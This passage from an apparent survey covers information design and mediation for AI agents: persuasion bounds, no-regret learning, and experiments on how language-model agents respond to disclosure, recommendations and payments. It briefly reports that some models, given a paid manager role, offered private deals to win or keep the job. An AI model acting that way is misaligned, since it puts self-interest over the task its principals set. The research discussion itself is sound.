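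A Bayesian agent can interpret a signal the first time it hears it, but an agent that runs a separate learning rule for each signal has to learn how to respond to each one from scratch. If its regret after n occurrences of a signal is √n, then S equally common signals over T rounds give a total of S × √(T/S) = √(ST). A hundred signals therefore produce ten times as much total regret as one, and the average regret per round takes a hundred times as many rounds to fall to the same level. Lin and Chen's general bound also grows with the square root of the number of actions, or in proportion to the number of actions for swap regret.

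Suppose the mediator sends a signal once every hundred rounds, and the agent gains 0.05 by following it, about as much as by following "invest" under the 76% policy. After the signal has been sent n times, the agent may have ignored it up to √n/0.05 times, or a 20/√n share of the time. To be sure this share has fallen to 10%, the mediator has to send the signal 40,000 times, which takes 4 million rounds. At one round per second, that is 46 days, compared with 11 hours for a signal sent every round.

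This is a worst case, but chance alone causes a long delay. If investing pays 1 or −1, an agent needs about 1,600 trials before an average gain of 0.05 is two standard errors above zero. For the rare signal, those trials take 160,000 rounds. The delay falls with the square of the gain, so a mediator can speed up learning by making rare signals more valuable to follow.

Slow learning of a rare signal reduces the mediator's average result only slightly, unless other signals depend on it. In the general construction that Morris and colleagues use to rule out bad equilibria, each agent gets a number and acts because agents with lower numbers act. With the settings considered earlier, most numbers come up at most about once in a thousand rounds. Agents would have to learn to act on the lowest numbers first, since acting on a higher number may not be worthwhile until the others have learned to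 act on the numbers below it.

### Doing without a common prior

A learner doesn't have to know the prior, but the bounds above still assume that one exists and that the mediator knows it. *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent* (Camara, Hartline and Johnsen, 2020) drops both assumptions. The states can come in any order, even one chosen by an adversary, and both sides see the state after each round. In the paper's main example, a drug company designs a trial for each new drug, and a regulator decides whether to approve it.

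The company makes a *calibrated* forecast for each drug, meaning that about 40% of the drugs given a 40% chance of being good turn out to be good. It then treats the forecast as a shared prior and chooses the trial that is best for the company when the regulator responds approximately optimally. If the regulator knows no more than the company and learns well enough, the company does about as well in the long run as it would have with the best single trial design, taking into account how the regulator would have responded to it.

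Low ordinary regret is too weak a condition for this. An agent with extra information can do better than the condition requires, so it can still have no regret if it uses that information only when it likes the mediator's policy. Camara and colleagues therefore assume low *counterfactual internal regret*, which means the agent does almost as well as it could have with all the information that its behaviour under other policies would reveal.

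The error in their forecasts can grow exponentially with the number of states. Collina, Roth and Shao (2023), in *Efficient Prior-Free Mechanisms for No-Regret Agents*, reduce this to polynomial growth by requiring the forecasts to be unbiased only in cases that matter for the policy chosen or the action expected. They also look for *stable* policies, under which any other action either leaves the agent substantially worse off or makes almost no difference to the mediator. Such policies exist for persuading one agent when there are two states, but not in every game.

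### Agents that respond only approximately

Agents make mistakes for reasons other than learning. The 80% policy leaves them indifferent, so they refuse if their prior is even slightly lower. Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response*, point out that a small fault in the mediator's randomising device can also make them refuse. In their example, a third of all apples are good, and a seller praises every good apple and 49.9% of the bad ones. If the device praises 50.1% of the bad ones instead, the buyer never buys.

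The cautious policy's 76% target leaves some room for error. The table compares this target with others in the investment example, for an agent that expects the other to invest whenever it is told to. The last two columns assume *quantal response*, in which an agent takes each action with probability proportional to exp(λ × its expected payoff), so a higher λ means fewer mistakes.

| Target | Gain from following "invest" | Lowest prior at which the agent obeys | Actual investment, λ = 20 | Actual investment, λ = 100 |
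|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 0.40 | 40% | 40% |
| 78% | 0.03 | 0.39 | 49% | 72% |
| 76% | 0.05 | 0.375 | 56% | 76% |
| 70% | 0.14 | 0.33 | 66% | 70% |

At the 80% target, a quantal agent that receives the signal "invest" is indifferent and invests half the time, however high λ is. Lowering the target to 76% almost eliminates this problem when λ is 100. When λ is 20, the coin-toss policy, which has a 70% target, is close to the best available.

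Feng, Ho and Tang (2022), in *Rationality-Robust Information Design*, prove that this pattern holds generally for one agent with two actions, if the mediator's payoff doesn't depend on the state. The more rational the agent, the less the best policy reveals. A mediator that doesn't know λ can use the policy designed for a perfectly rational agent and still get at least half of what it could have achieved, if that policy reveals each unfavourable state separately. Lumping these states together as "stay out" can do much worse, because a quantal agent sometimes invests against advice, and does so more often on average if it knows which bad projects are only slightly bad. However, a learner would have to learn each extra signal. If the mediator's payoff does depend on the state, a mediator that knows nothing about λ can't guarantee itself any fixed share of the best result.

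The margin the mediator needs depends on the kind of mistake the agent makes. Under the 76% policy, an agent that never gives up more than 0.01 of payoff on a single decision will always follow the recommendation, but a learner with average regret of 0.01 per round could ignore a quarter of the recommendations, because only its average loss has to be small.

Plain recommendations can also stop being enough. Yang and Zhang give an example with two actions and three states in which plain recommendations achieve at most half of what the best policy achieves when the agent may choose any nearly optimal action. The mediator may need an extra signal after which it can tolerate either action. Finding the best policy is then NP-hard in general, but not if the number of states or actions is small.

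If the agent's errors follow a fixed bias, the mediator can learn that bias. The method in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) keeps a range of possible biases, uses policies that are safe for the whole range, and adds tests that narrow the range.

Lowering the target works only if some belief makes the mediator's preferred action strictly best for the agent. *Persuading a Behavioral Agent* (Chen and Lin, 2023) gives an example with two equally likely states where no belief does. The first action always gives the agent 0, while the second gives 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. The mediator wants the first action in the first state, where the agent is indifferent. Full disclosure achieves this half the time if the agent breaks ties in the mediator's favour, but under any signalling policy the agent loses nothing by always taking the second action. A small payment for taking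 the first action in the first state would make the agent strictly prefer it there, which information alone cannot do.

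## What experiments with language-model agents show

A language-model agent picks an action after reading a description of its situation. It is not guaranteed to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule or to reduce its regret as it plays. Researchers have begun to test how such agents respond to information and incentives. Most of these tests use simple disclosure rules, such as revealing everyone's costs or letting some agents watch others, rather than optimal signalling policies.

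### Telling agents what the others want

Erdogan and colleagues tested ten models in three kinds of market and told each agent to maximise its own gains. In the main experiments, all agents in a market used the same model. Each agent always knew its own values. Under coarse disclosure it also learned a limited fact about the others, and under full disclosure it learned their exact values or costs.

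In the trading market, two agents could exchange two goods over at most eight messages. Each held more of the good that the other preferred. Under coarse disclosure, an agent learned which good the other preferred, and under full disclosure it also learned by how much. In the auction, three buyers and three sellers each named one price at the same time. Coarse disclosure here was a ranking of the buyers by value and the sellers by cost. The figures below are shares of the maximum possible gains, over 90 trading markets or 30 auctions.

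| Market and model | Coarse disclosure | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Trade, GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Trade, GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Trade, GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| Trade, Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Auction, Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Auction, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Auction, Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction, Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.1 already achieved close to the maximum gains in trade, so exact values could hardly help them find better exchanges. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 had been missing about 30% of the possible gains.

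In one of the trading markets, knowing the other agent's exact values can lead to a lower total gain. Agent A starts with two units of X and one of Y, and B with one of X and two of Y. A values X at 30 and Y at 70, while B values X at 80 and Y at 20. If they swap two units for two, A gains 80 and B gains 120, for the best possible total of 200. If A gives only one X for two Y, A gains 110 and B gains 40, so the total falls to 150. To tell whether B would accept the second deal, A needs to know B's values and not only that B prefers X.

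Full disclosure led several models to make more counteroffers that raise the proposer's gain but lower the total. In markets where B had more room to do this, GPT-6 Sol's average rose from 0.63 to 1.50 such counteroffers per negotiation. B's gain rose by 11 percentage points of the maximum total, and A's fell by more than 22. But GPT-6 Luna also made more of these counteroffers and still achieved a higher total, because better offers outweighed them.

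### Good offers that come to nothing

Erdogan and colleagues separate finding a good deal from completing it. They score the best offer either agent made that would have benefited both, and compare that score with the final outcome. For auctions, they calculate what the agents would have gained if every profitable pair the auction matched had traded. For Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, this figure stayed above 99% under full disclosure. The auction matched the right buyers and sellers, but their prices stopped them from trading.

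Suppose a buyer values an item at 80 and the seller's cost is 40. If both know this, the buyer may bid 45 and the seller may ask 75, each hoping to get most of the 40 gain from trade, and no sale takes place. Any price between 40 and 80 is an equilibrium if both name it, so the agents have to settle on one, and each tries for the one it likes best. Full disclosure led sellers to set higher markups over cost in all ten models and buyers to offer less in nine.

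A bargaining experiment shows the same pattern. A buyer and a seller alternated price offers, and the score was 1 for an equal division of the gains, less for an unequal one and 0 for no deal. With six messages, moving from coarse to full disclosure raised Grok 4.7's score for its best offers from 0.79 to 0.97 but lowered its score for outcomes from 0.71 to 0.17. It reached a deal every time under full disclosure, compared with 80% of the time under coarse disclosure, but a typical deal was very unequal (a 95–5 division would score 0.19). The same change raised GPT-6 Sol's score for outcomes from 0.71 to 0.83.

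The best level of disclosure also depends on how hard it is to find a deal. When there were ten goods to trade instead of two, full disclosure improved the best offer for all ten models and the outcome for nine of them. GPT-5.1, which had done worse under full disclosure with two goods, rose from 63.8% to 80.4% with ten.

Full disclosure also lowered auction gains when Erdogan and colleagues paired different models instead of copies of the same one. Gains fell in all six pairings of the four models, by 5 to 15 percentage points. The study's main weakness is that its confidence intervals reflect differences between markets but not between repeated answers to the same prompt. The markets were also chosen for particular features, such as room for one side to gain at the other's expense, so they don't show how often disclosure would hurt in practice.

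### Letting agents watch one another

Ilami and Heydari varied what agents could see of each other's past actions. Ten copies of Qwen2.5 7B, a small model with 7 billion parameters, played each game for 20 rounds. By default, an agent saw its own history and an anonymous summary of the group's last result. The operator could add up to 90 links, each showing one agent what another had done. The study included 1,080 episodes, 12 for each combination of game and condition.

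The scores below are group totals in which later rounds count slightly less, so they can be compared only within a game.

| Game | Each agent's choice | No links | All 90 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Take a safe reward or try an unknown one | 1,823 | 2,031 |
| Sum guessing | A number, so that the group's total hits a hidden target | −8,640 | −5,665 |
| Stag hunt | Stag, which pays only if all ten choose it, or hare | 2,082 | 2,408 |
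| Public goods | How many of 20 tokens to give to a shared pool | 9,299 | 5,514 |
| Threshold public goods | The same, but the project pays only after the group has given enough | 3,628 | 2,793 |
| Crowded bar | Go to a bar that is pleasant unless seven or more go, or stay at home | 192 | 125 |

More observation tended to help in the first two games and hurt in the last three. The stag hunt showed no clear trend. In the threshold game, though, the score fell, recovered almost completely at 70 links and then dropped to its lowest point at 90.

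In the public goods game, each token an agent gives returns 0.5 to the giver and 5 to the group. Judging from the scores, agents gave about 13 tokens per round with no observation links and about 6 with all of them. Keeping every token is dominant in a single round, so a standard analysis predicts no contributions in either case. Instead, the agents were generous by default and copied each other's lower contributions when they could see them. Agents moved towards what they had just seen others do in five of the six games, and away from it in the sixth, the bar game.

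Information alone can't make full contribution an equilibrium of the one-round game, but payment can. An agent gains 10 by withholding all 20 of its tokens, so the mediator would have to pay the group 100 per round for full contribution. That is much less than the 800 per round that full contribution adds to the group's total compared with no contribution.

The bar game shows that a disclosure rule can do much worse than a good signalling policy. Each visitor gets 10 if at most six agents go and −2 otherwise, and an agent who stays at home gets 1. A mediator could pick six agents at random each round, tell them to go and tell the others to stay. Everyone would have a reason to obey, because a seventh visitor would get −2 instead of 1. Over the 20 rounds, the group would score about 821, more than four times what it scored without links. With all 90 links, the group scored about the same as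 if everyone had always stayed at home.

Who watched whom mattered mainly in the last three games. With the number of links fixed at 40, two tight clusters joined by a bridge did worst in all three, scoring 13% to 33% below the best arrangement. Ilami and Heydari suggest that harmful habits became entrenched inside each cluster.

All of these results come from one small model, and another model might copy high contributions instead of low ones, or hardly copy at all. The wording of the prompts may also matter. The bar prompt told agents that going was usually the better choice, and the games were adjusted in pilot runs until information had room to make a difference. The comparison between the two groups had only three games on each side, so its p-value of 0.05 is the lowest it could have produced.

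The stag hunt also bears on favourable selection. Even without links, the group achieved about 81% of the maximum score, so the agents must usually have chosen stag together. But they were told in the prompt that everyone would earn far more that way. In a stag hunt that Tewolde and colleagues ran as a check, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly failed to find the better equilibrium, so a mediator can't assume that a more capable model will choose it.

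### Models as senders and receivers

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, tested models on 475 debate claims. A sender argued for a claim, and a receiver gave its view on a seven-point scale before and after. When the receiver was the small model Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-R1 as the sender raised the average answer by 0.23 points with one message and 1.27 points over three rounds. GPT-4o raised it by 0.06 and 0.62 points.

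The receiver mattered at least as much as the sender. DeepSeek-R1's single message moved Mistral 7B by 1.48 points, over six times as far as it moved Llama. An untrained sender with 3 billion parameters moved Mistral by 1.21 points. Reinforcement learning increased this to 1.45, and the sender also improved with receivers it had not trained against.

These gains are hard to explain if the receivers are Bayesian. When a Bayesian receiver has an accurate prior, signalling cannot change its average belief. If it rounds its belief to the nearest point on the scale, even the best signalling policy can raise its average answer by at most 1 point, by pushing beliefs just past the rounding thresholds. Mistral's average answer rose by more than that. Its starting views may have been inaccurate, or it may not have allowed for the sender arguing for the claim whether or not it was true.

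The receivers also saw only an argument, so they had no signalling policy to reason about. In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025), the persuader describes its own information structure during the conversation. The paper contrasts this with an earlier method, Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion, which writes the signalling policy into the receiver's prompt. The earlier method is closer to commitment, because describing a policy doesn't bind the persuader to it.

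Some models can work out what the theory predicts. *Information Bargaining* (2025) tested five models on 62 persuasion problems with known solutions. Only o3 and DeepSeek-R1 matched the solutions closely enough for the researchers to use them in the main experiments. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

### Whether models update by Bayes' rule

A mediator needs to know how far a signal will move an agent's belief. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave six models evidence from historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The models acted as the court and decided after each of three rounds whether to convict. The evidence against the defendant came first in one condition and last in the other. The models had seen the same evidence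 by the end of both conditions, so a Bayesian court would reach the same verdict in each.

The models came fairly close to Bayesian updating. They convicted more often when the evidence was stronger, and the order of the evidence mattered only somewhat. Large models' stated beliefs correlated moderately with Bayesian predictions, while smaller models' beliefs were noisier. But another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had rated the strength of the evidence, so some of the mismatch may have arisen because the models disagreed with its ratings, not because they updated incorrectly.

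Instructions can change how a model updates its beliefs. Cheng and colleagues told large models to follow a particular non-Bayesian rule, such as staying closer to the prior, and the models could do so approximately. An owner could therefore make an agent harder to persuade by adding a line to its prompt. The wording of a signal may also matter. Cheng and colleagues describe work by Paul Duetting and co-authors in which the mediator chooses how to frame its information, and a language model serves as a proxy for the beliefs each framing would produce.

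*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) used a different benchmark. It compared the final beliefs of GPT-4o and Claude with those implied by the models' own priors and their estimates of how likely the evidence was under each hypothesis. The final beliefs were broadly accurate, though the errors were statistically significant. In one scenario, however, about three-quarters of GPT-4o's final beliefs and nine-tenths of Claude's were at 95% or higher, and an agent can easily be accurate when the evidence seems conclusive. The policies in the investment example rely on beliefs close to 50%, where a small error changes the decision.

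Language models can also get worse at updating their beliefs during a long interaction. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, studied Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. They trained simple classifiers to read a model's beliefs from its internal activity, and also asked the model to state its beliefs. The internal beliefs were usually more accurate than the stated ones. In repeated two-player games, the correlation between internal updates and Bayesian updates fell by more than half by round 10. Llama's internal beliefs at first moved about as far as Bayes' rule required, but later moved too little.

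Even slight under-reaction of this kind would make a finely tuned policy fail. Suppose an agent changes its log-odds (the logarithm of the odds it gives to a good project) by only a fraction of what Bayes' rule requires. Under the policy that aims for 80% joint investment, the agent refuses to invest if that fraction is below 1. The policy that aims for 76% works down to a fraction of about 0.79, and the coin-toss policy, which aims for 70%, works down to about 0.58.

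### From belief to action

An agent also has to act on what it believes. Sobotka and colleagues calculated that each model would have earned more in about 95% of the repeated games by choosing the best response to its own internal belief. Llama achieved only about a third of the possible improvement over random play, although its internal beliefs contained nearly all the information it needed to achieve the rest.

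Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed what the models did but didn't consistently raise their payoffs. A mediator that only reports the chance of a good project might therefore change an agent's action without improving it. Part of the problem was that the models preferred certain action labels, whatever the payoffs. The prompt also asked for only a single letter, so models that can reason in writing first may do better.

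A recommendation avoids some of this difficulty because it names the action. The closest thing to one in these experiments is a variant of the trading market in which Erdogan and colleagues added a third copy of the model as a mediator. They told it to maximise the total gains and propose one trade, which went ahead only if both agents privately accepted. With full information about the agents' values, the mediator came close to the maximum. In the same markets, agents that negotiated directly did better under coarse disclosure than under full disclosure. An orchestrator may therefore do well to use exact values itself without passing them on to the agents.

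But agreeing to such a proposal is easy if it benefits both agents, since the alternative is no trade. The experiment doesn't show whether an agent would follow a recommendation that left it nearly indifferent. Agents also sometimes misjudge their interests when they accept an offer. When Claude Sonnet 5 bargained with no information about the other side, it tried to accept a deal worse for it than no deal in 8.9% of negotiations, but it never did so with full information.

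Tewolde and colleagues tested the stronger kind of mediator, to which agents can hand over their move. Six models, each instructed to maximise its own points, played four social dilemmas. The agents proposed and voted on the mediator's rules. The average payoff was 0.07 with no mechanism and 0.70 with a mediator, on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. GPT-4o scored 0.24 with a mediator. It sometimes identified delegating as its dominant action but still randomised, to "stay unpredictable".

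None of these experiments measures how often agents obey private recommendations when the mediator has fixed its policy in advance and explained it to them. The investment example would make a simple test. The prompt would state the payoffs and the probability of hearing "invest" when the project is bad, and the experimenter would vary that probability. Agents that fit the theory and expect each other to obey would follow the recommendation when the probability is below two-thirds and ignore it when the probability is higher.

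The obedience inequalities assume that an agent's own choice gives it no evidence about what the others will do. This assumption may also fail when the agents are copies of the same model. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gives agents a single number for how similar they are to the other player, and reports that such signals can induce cooperation. An agent that expects a similar player to decide as it does may prefer to cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma. If so, a mediator could use information alone to achieve outcomes that require payment under the theory.

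### How agents respond to payments

Contracts provide the clearest evidence that incentives can change what models do. When Tewolde and colleagues let agents in their dilemmas agree to pay one another, the average score rose to 0.80, the highest of any mechanism. The proposed contracts made cooperation at least weakly dominant 94% of the time in the public goods game and 81% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma. But the agents chose the payments, so the results don't show how cooperation would change if an outside payer offered a little more or less.

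Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, gave one agent, the manager, the power to reward and punish. Groups of five played a public goods game in which each agent had 20 tokens and got back 0.32 for every token contributed. The manager saw who had contributed and could spend up to 10 tokens on rewards and up to 10 on punishments. Each token spent raised or lowered another agent's payoff by 3.

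An agent gains 13.6 by keeping all 20 tokens rather than contributing them, so rewards big enough to make four workers contribute everything would total 54.4, but the manager could add at most 30. Punishment can do more with the same budget, because a manager who threatens to take 30 from a lone free-rider spends nothing if nobody free-rides. A mediator that can only pay can't make this threat.

The study reports that Grok 3's cooperation rate rose from 16% to 100% once a manager could punish it. However, the groups with managers could also send messages, while the groups at 16% could not. In another of the experiments, Grok reached 95% with messages but no manager. Qwen Plus reached 62% with messages alone and 56% to 76% with both messages and a manager. Most of the apparent effect of enforcement may therefore come from communication.

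A cleaner comparison uses groups of different models that could all send messages. Removing the manager lowered cooperation by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in the standard mixes that included Qwen, and by only 0.5 points in the one that did not. But the measure is loose. Any contribution above zero counted as cooperation, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 100% in the baseline while giving half its tokens. The baselines also vary a lot. Without messages or a manager, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 96% of the time in one experiment and 55.5% in another.

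There is less evidence on the effect of payment size. Seyedin and colleagues also varied the manager's salary. When the manager earned 5 extra tokens per round, Gemini, DeepSeek V3 and Grok began offering private deals to win or keep the job, which they had not done without a salary. They conclude that it matters whether the job pays or costs, but not how much. However, they tested only one positive salary and compared costs of 3 and 5 tokens. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) found that GPT-4o's rates of choosing each action stayed fairly steady when the payoffs within a game changed, while people's choices varied significantly. GPT-4o also cooperated more than people did, so the steadiness was not just consistent selfishness. That experiment limited answers to 20 characters, which left no room for reasoning.

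None of these studies measures the price of a target. An experimenter could measure it in the investment example by hiding the state, recommending investment in every round and varying the payment for following the recommendation. Agents that expect each other to invest should refuse any payment below 0.2 and accept any payment above it. If they needed 0.3 each, the mediator would have to pay 0.6 per round instead of 0.4. If their choices hardly changed with the payment, the mediator could not use the theory's price to decide what to offer.

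## What an orchestrator must be able to do for the theory to apply

Most of the results so far assume that the mediator keeps to its policy, that private messages stay private, that each agent decides separately, and that the agents want what the mediator pays them. Any of these assumptions may fail for an orchestrator of AI agents, but some of the failures matter less than they seem to.

### Keeping to a policy

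Without commitment, a recommendation is *cheap talk*, a message that binds nobody and has no direct effect on the sender's payoff. The agents in the investment example would ignore it because the platform earns its fee either way. Several arrangements weaker than full commitment can prevent this.

In *Credible Persuasion* (Lin and Liu, 2022), everyone can see a tally of how often the sender sends each message, but nobody can check the individual messages. In the paper's example, 30% of used cars are good, and buyers want a car only if it is at least as likely to be good as bad. A dealer who could commit to a policy would pass every good car and 3/7 of the bad ones, and sell 60% of all cars. But if the dealer gets 2 from any sale, 1 from keeping a good car and nothing from keeping a bad one, it would rather fail all the good cars and pass bad ones in their place, which it can do without changing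 the 60% tally. Buyers can foresee this, so they buy nothing.

A school that grades students for employers may gain more from placing an able student than a weak one. Swapping their grades would then hurt the school, so it can keep its best grading policy.

If the sender's payoff doesn't depend on the state, the sender gains nothing from swapping messages, and Lin and Liu prove that every policy is then credible. This applies to the platform as long as its fee is the same on good and bad projects. A public record of saying "invest" in 80% of rounds would be enough, unless the platform could keep for itself the good projects that the agents turned down. Lin and Liu's extension to several receivers covers only public messages. With private signals, the record would probably have to show how often the sender used each combination of messages. An orchestrator could publish those totals for past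 rounds without revealing the current messages.

An orchestrator may also follow its policy only some of the time, for example because its operator can override it. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) models this with a head of state who wants a firm to invest and commissions a report from the central bank. The firm invests 2 if it thinks the chance of a good economy is at least 3/4, 1 if it thinks the chance is between 1/4 and 3/4, and otherwise nothing. The prior is 1/2. If the bank always publishes what its announced method produces, the best report raises average investment from 1 to 1.5. If the head of state can dictate the result a third of the time, the best report is one designed to reveal whether the economy is good, and average investment is 4/3. If the head of state can dictate the result any more often, average investment drops to 1, the same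 as with no report.

The investment example has a similar sharp threshold. Suppose the platform's owner sometimes steps in and says "invest" whether the project is good or bad, and the agents know how often this happens but not when. They will follow a recommendation to invest as long as at most two-thirds of bad projects get one. If the owner steps in a third of the time, the official policy can recommend half of the bad projects, since 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, and the agents still invest 80% of the time. If the owner steps in two-thirds of the time, the official policy has to reject every bad project to achieve the same result. If the owner steps in more often than that, no policy works and the agents never invest.

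### Evidence and deposits in place of a promise

Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, point out that with commitment, the agent knows which test the sender ran, sees every result, and can trust that the results are real. Their model assumes only the last of these. The sender runs tests that the agent can't observe, then shows whichever results it likes. The sender can still often do as well as with full commitment.

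Suppose the mediator has time for one test in half of all rounds and two in the other half, and the agents don't know which. The test passes every good project and 54% of bad ones. The mediator shows both agents a pass if it has one, so they see a pass for about two-thirds of bad projects, as the 80% policy requires. When they see a pass, the agents allow for a possible second test and put the chance that the project is good at 0.5. They stay out if they see anything else.

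This is less reliable if the agents can't dismiss a proof. In the central bank example, the leader's best report is sometimes unfavourable even though the economy is good, but a leader who could prove the economy was good would show the proof instead. In a related model, *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) shows that problems of this kind can leave the sender strictly worse off than with commitment, depending on how many tests it is likely to be able to run. The investment example avoids the problem because its policy never rejects a good project.

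Geffner's lottery over payment schemes replaces the commitment to disclose with a commitment to pay. In the investment example, the platform could place a deposit larger than both fees with a third party and then privately draw one of two contracts. With probability 1/3, the contract requires the third party to destroy the deposit if anyone invests in a bad project. With probability 2/3, the contract has no conditions. The platform recommends only good projects under the strict contract and every project under the other, so overall it recommends two-thirds of bad projects. The third party never has to destroy the deposit, and the platform follows the 80% policy without committing to it.

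The orchestrator must keep the draw private. If the agents saw it, they would follow recommendations under the strict contract and ignore them under the other, so they would invest only about 13% of the time. Verifying the state afterwards is easier for code with a test suite than for strategic advice. The deposit works for two agents as well as one, as long as they hear the same recommendation and expect each other to follow it.

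The result also depends on favourable selection, because an agent can always ignore advice. If a single agent ignores it, Geffner's results imply that the sender can secure only what it would get by paying for one fixed action. For an agent that can count on the other to invest, this amount is the platform's fee from that agent minus 0.2, or zero if the fee is below 0.2.

### Published code and logs

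An orchestrator that is an ordinary program could commit by publishing its code, but the agents would need some way to check that the published program is the one running and that nobody reruns its random draws until they give a result they like. The draws must also stay secret until the agents have acted. Geffner mentions research on *program equilibrium*, in which players commit to programs that can read one another's code and can thereby avoid the bad outcome of the prisoner's dilemma.

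Publishing the prompt of a language-model orchestrator would achieve less, because a model instructed to recommend two-thirds of bad projects may not do so. Papamarkou and colleagues argue for keeping probabilities and decisions in a control layer outside the language models, which they say do not in general update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Their aim is better decisions, but a separate layer would also be easier to inspect.

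Logs are weaker than code because they show only what has happened. They restrain an orchestrator that wants agents to follow its messages in the future, and agents that learn from experience rely on the record anyway. How well a log can replace code depends on what it contains. A complete log of tests, states and messages would let agents check the whole policy. A count of messages is enough under Lin and Liu's conditions, and authenticated test results are enough under Arieli and Stewart's. An orchestrator that writes its own log could leave entries out, so somebody else has to keep the log or sign its contents.

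### Keeping messages apart

Agents on the same system may share a memory, read each other's inputs or ask each other what they heard. In the investment example, such leaks reduce what the orchestrator can guarantee with private signals from 0.64 to 0.533.

The damage from a leak can be much worse. *Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion* (Haghtalab, Qiao and Yang, 2024) describes a seller with three buyers. The seller recommends a good product to all of them. It always recommends a bad product to the first buyer, but recommends it to the second only about half the time and to the third, who is very sceptical, once in a thousand times. When the product is bad, this earns the seller about 0.9 on average. But if the third buyer tells the others that it was advised not to buy, they know the product is bad, and the seller's average falls to 0.002.

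The seller can recover some of the loss by adding noise. If it also advises random buyers against good products, a negative message no longer proves anything. With the right amount of noise, the buyers keep following positive recommendations after any one leak, and the seller earns about 0.22 on a bad product. (It must also recommend bad products only a quarter as often.)

Haghtalab and colleagues study a seller whose buyers don't affect one another. They find that if each further sale is worth no more than the one before, protecting against every possible set of k leaks reduces the seller's payoff by a factor that grows in proportion to k. If each sale is worth at least as much as the one before, the seller may keep only about 1/2ᵏ of its payoff. In some cases, private messages do no better than public ones once the number of leaks is proportional to the logarithm of the number of buyers.

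But more communication doesn't always protect the agents. *Persuasion Gains and Losses from Peer Communication* (Kerman, Tenev and Zabarnyi, 2025) gives an example in which a company needs five of nine clients to adopt its product. The product is good with probability 1/3, and a client adopts it if they believe it is at least as likely to be good as bad.

| Who sees whose messages | Links | Company's chance of success |
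|---|---|---|
| Nobody sees another client's | 0 | 14/15 |
| Four pairs share | 4 | 8/9 |
| Each client shares with two neighbours in a ring | 9 | 14/15 |
| Everyone shares with everyone | 36 | 2/3 |

Two clients in a pair see the same messages, so they always act alike. In the ring, each client sees three messages, but no client sees everything a neighbour sees. *Multi-Channel Bayesian Persuasion* shows that under this condition the sender can do as well as it could with fully private messages.

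The ring works for the company only if clients don't pass on what they hear from neighbours. Galperti and Perego (2025), in *Games with information constraints*, study messages that travel along every path in a network. In a ring, such messages would reach everyone, and the company's chance of success would fall to 2/3. Language-model agents can easily forward text, so an orchestrator should probably plan for forwarding unless it controls the channels between them.

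Galperti and Perego also show that, in place of obedience, each agent must be willing to follow its recommendation even though it knows the recommendations of every agent whose messages can reach it. They include cases where the mediator can speak to only some of the agents, as when an orchestrator briefs a lead agent that then informs the rest. An extra link can then help the mediator because it may open another, more private route to an agent.

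### Copies that deviate together

Obedience rules out gains for an agent that deviates while the others follow the plan. Two copies of one model may not deviate separately.

Suppose a marketplace wants two sellers' agents to compete on price. Each seller earns 4 if both keep prices high and 1 if both cut them. If only one cuts its price, it earns 6 and the other earns 0. This is the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, except that the mediator now wants the agents to defect. Cutting prices is dominant for each agent, so the target satisfies obedience and the mediator doesn't have to pay anything.

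Now suppose each agent thinks the other, being a copy, has probability c of making the same choice it does. It expects 4c from a high price and c + 6(1 − c) from a low one, so it keeps its price high if c is above 2/3. If the agents are certain that they will match, the marketplace has to pay each of them more than 3 to cut its price, although the required payment under the formula is zero.

Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Under *causal decision theory*, an agent should consider only what its choice causes, and choosing a high price does not cause its copy to do the same. Under *evidential decision theory*, the agent should treat its choice as evidence about what its copy will choose. The obedience inequalities assume that agents reason causally, but the experiments with similarity signals suggest that language models may not always do so.

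The same tendency can help the mediator. Under the policy that aims for 76% joint investment, an agent told to invest loses only if it invests alone, so copies that expect to make the same choice would invest without insurance.

Agents that can talk before acting might do the same. *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values* (2020) studies equilibria that survive such conversations in a class of coordination games. In these equilibria, the players never miscoordinate, and they choose the outcome they both prefer whenever there is one. This helps a mediator only if its target is the outcome they prefer.

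Copies of the same model can also make the same mistake at the same time. In the earlier example with 100 investors, the insurance bill was highest when exactly half of them invested. If half the agents ran on one model and half on another, and all the agents on one model misread the offer and didn't invest, the bill would reach that maximum.

To guard against joint deviations, a mediator can check whether any group of agents would gain by switching together, and include that gain in its payments. Geffner also cites work on adding new actions to a game so that an equilibrium survives deviations by groups.

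### Payment that counts

The theory measures payments in the same units as the agent's payoff. During training, an operator can raise a model's reward as a payment or lower it as a fine, at no cost. But training changes what the model tends to do and doesn't compensate it. A model that has received enough reward for following the recommendation "invest" may keep following it after the reward stops, even when that is bad for its owner, and may also start following recommendations it wasn't trained on. An orchestrator that runs other people's agents can't use this method.

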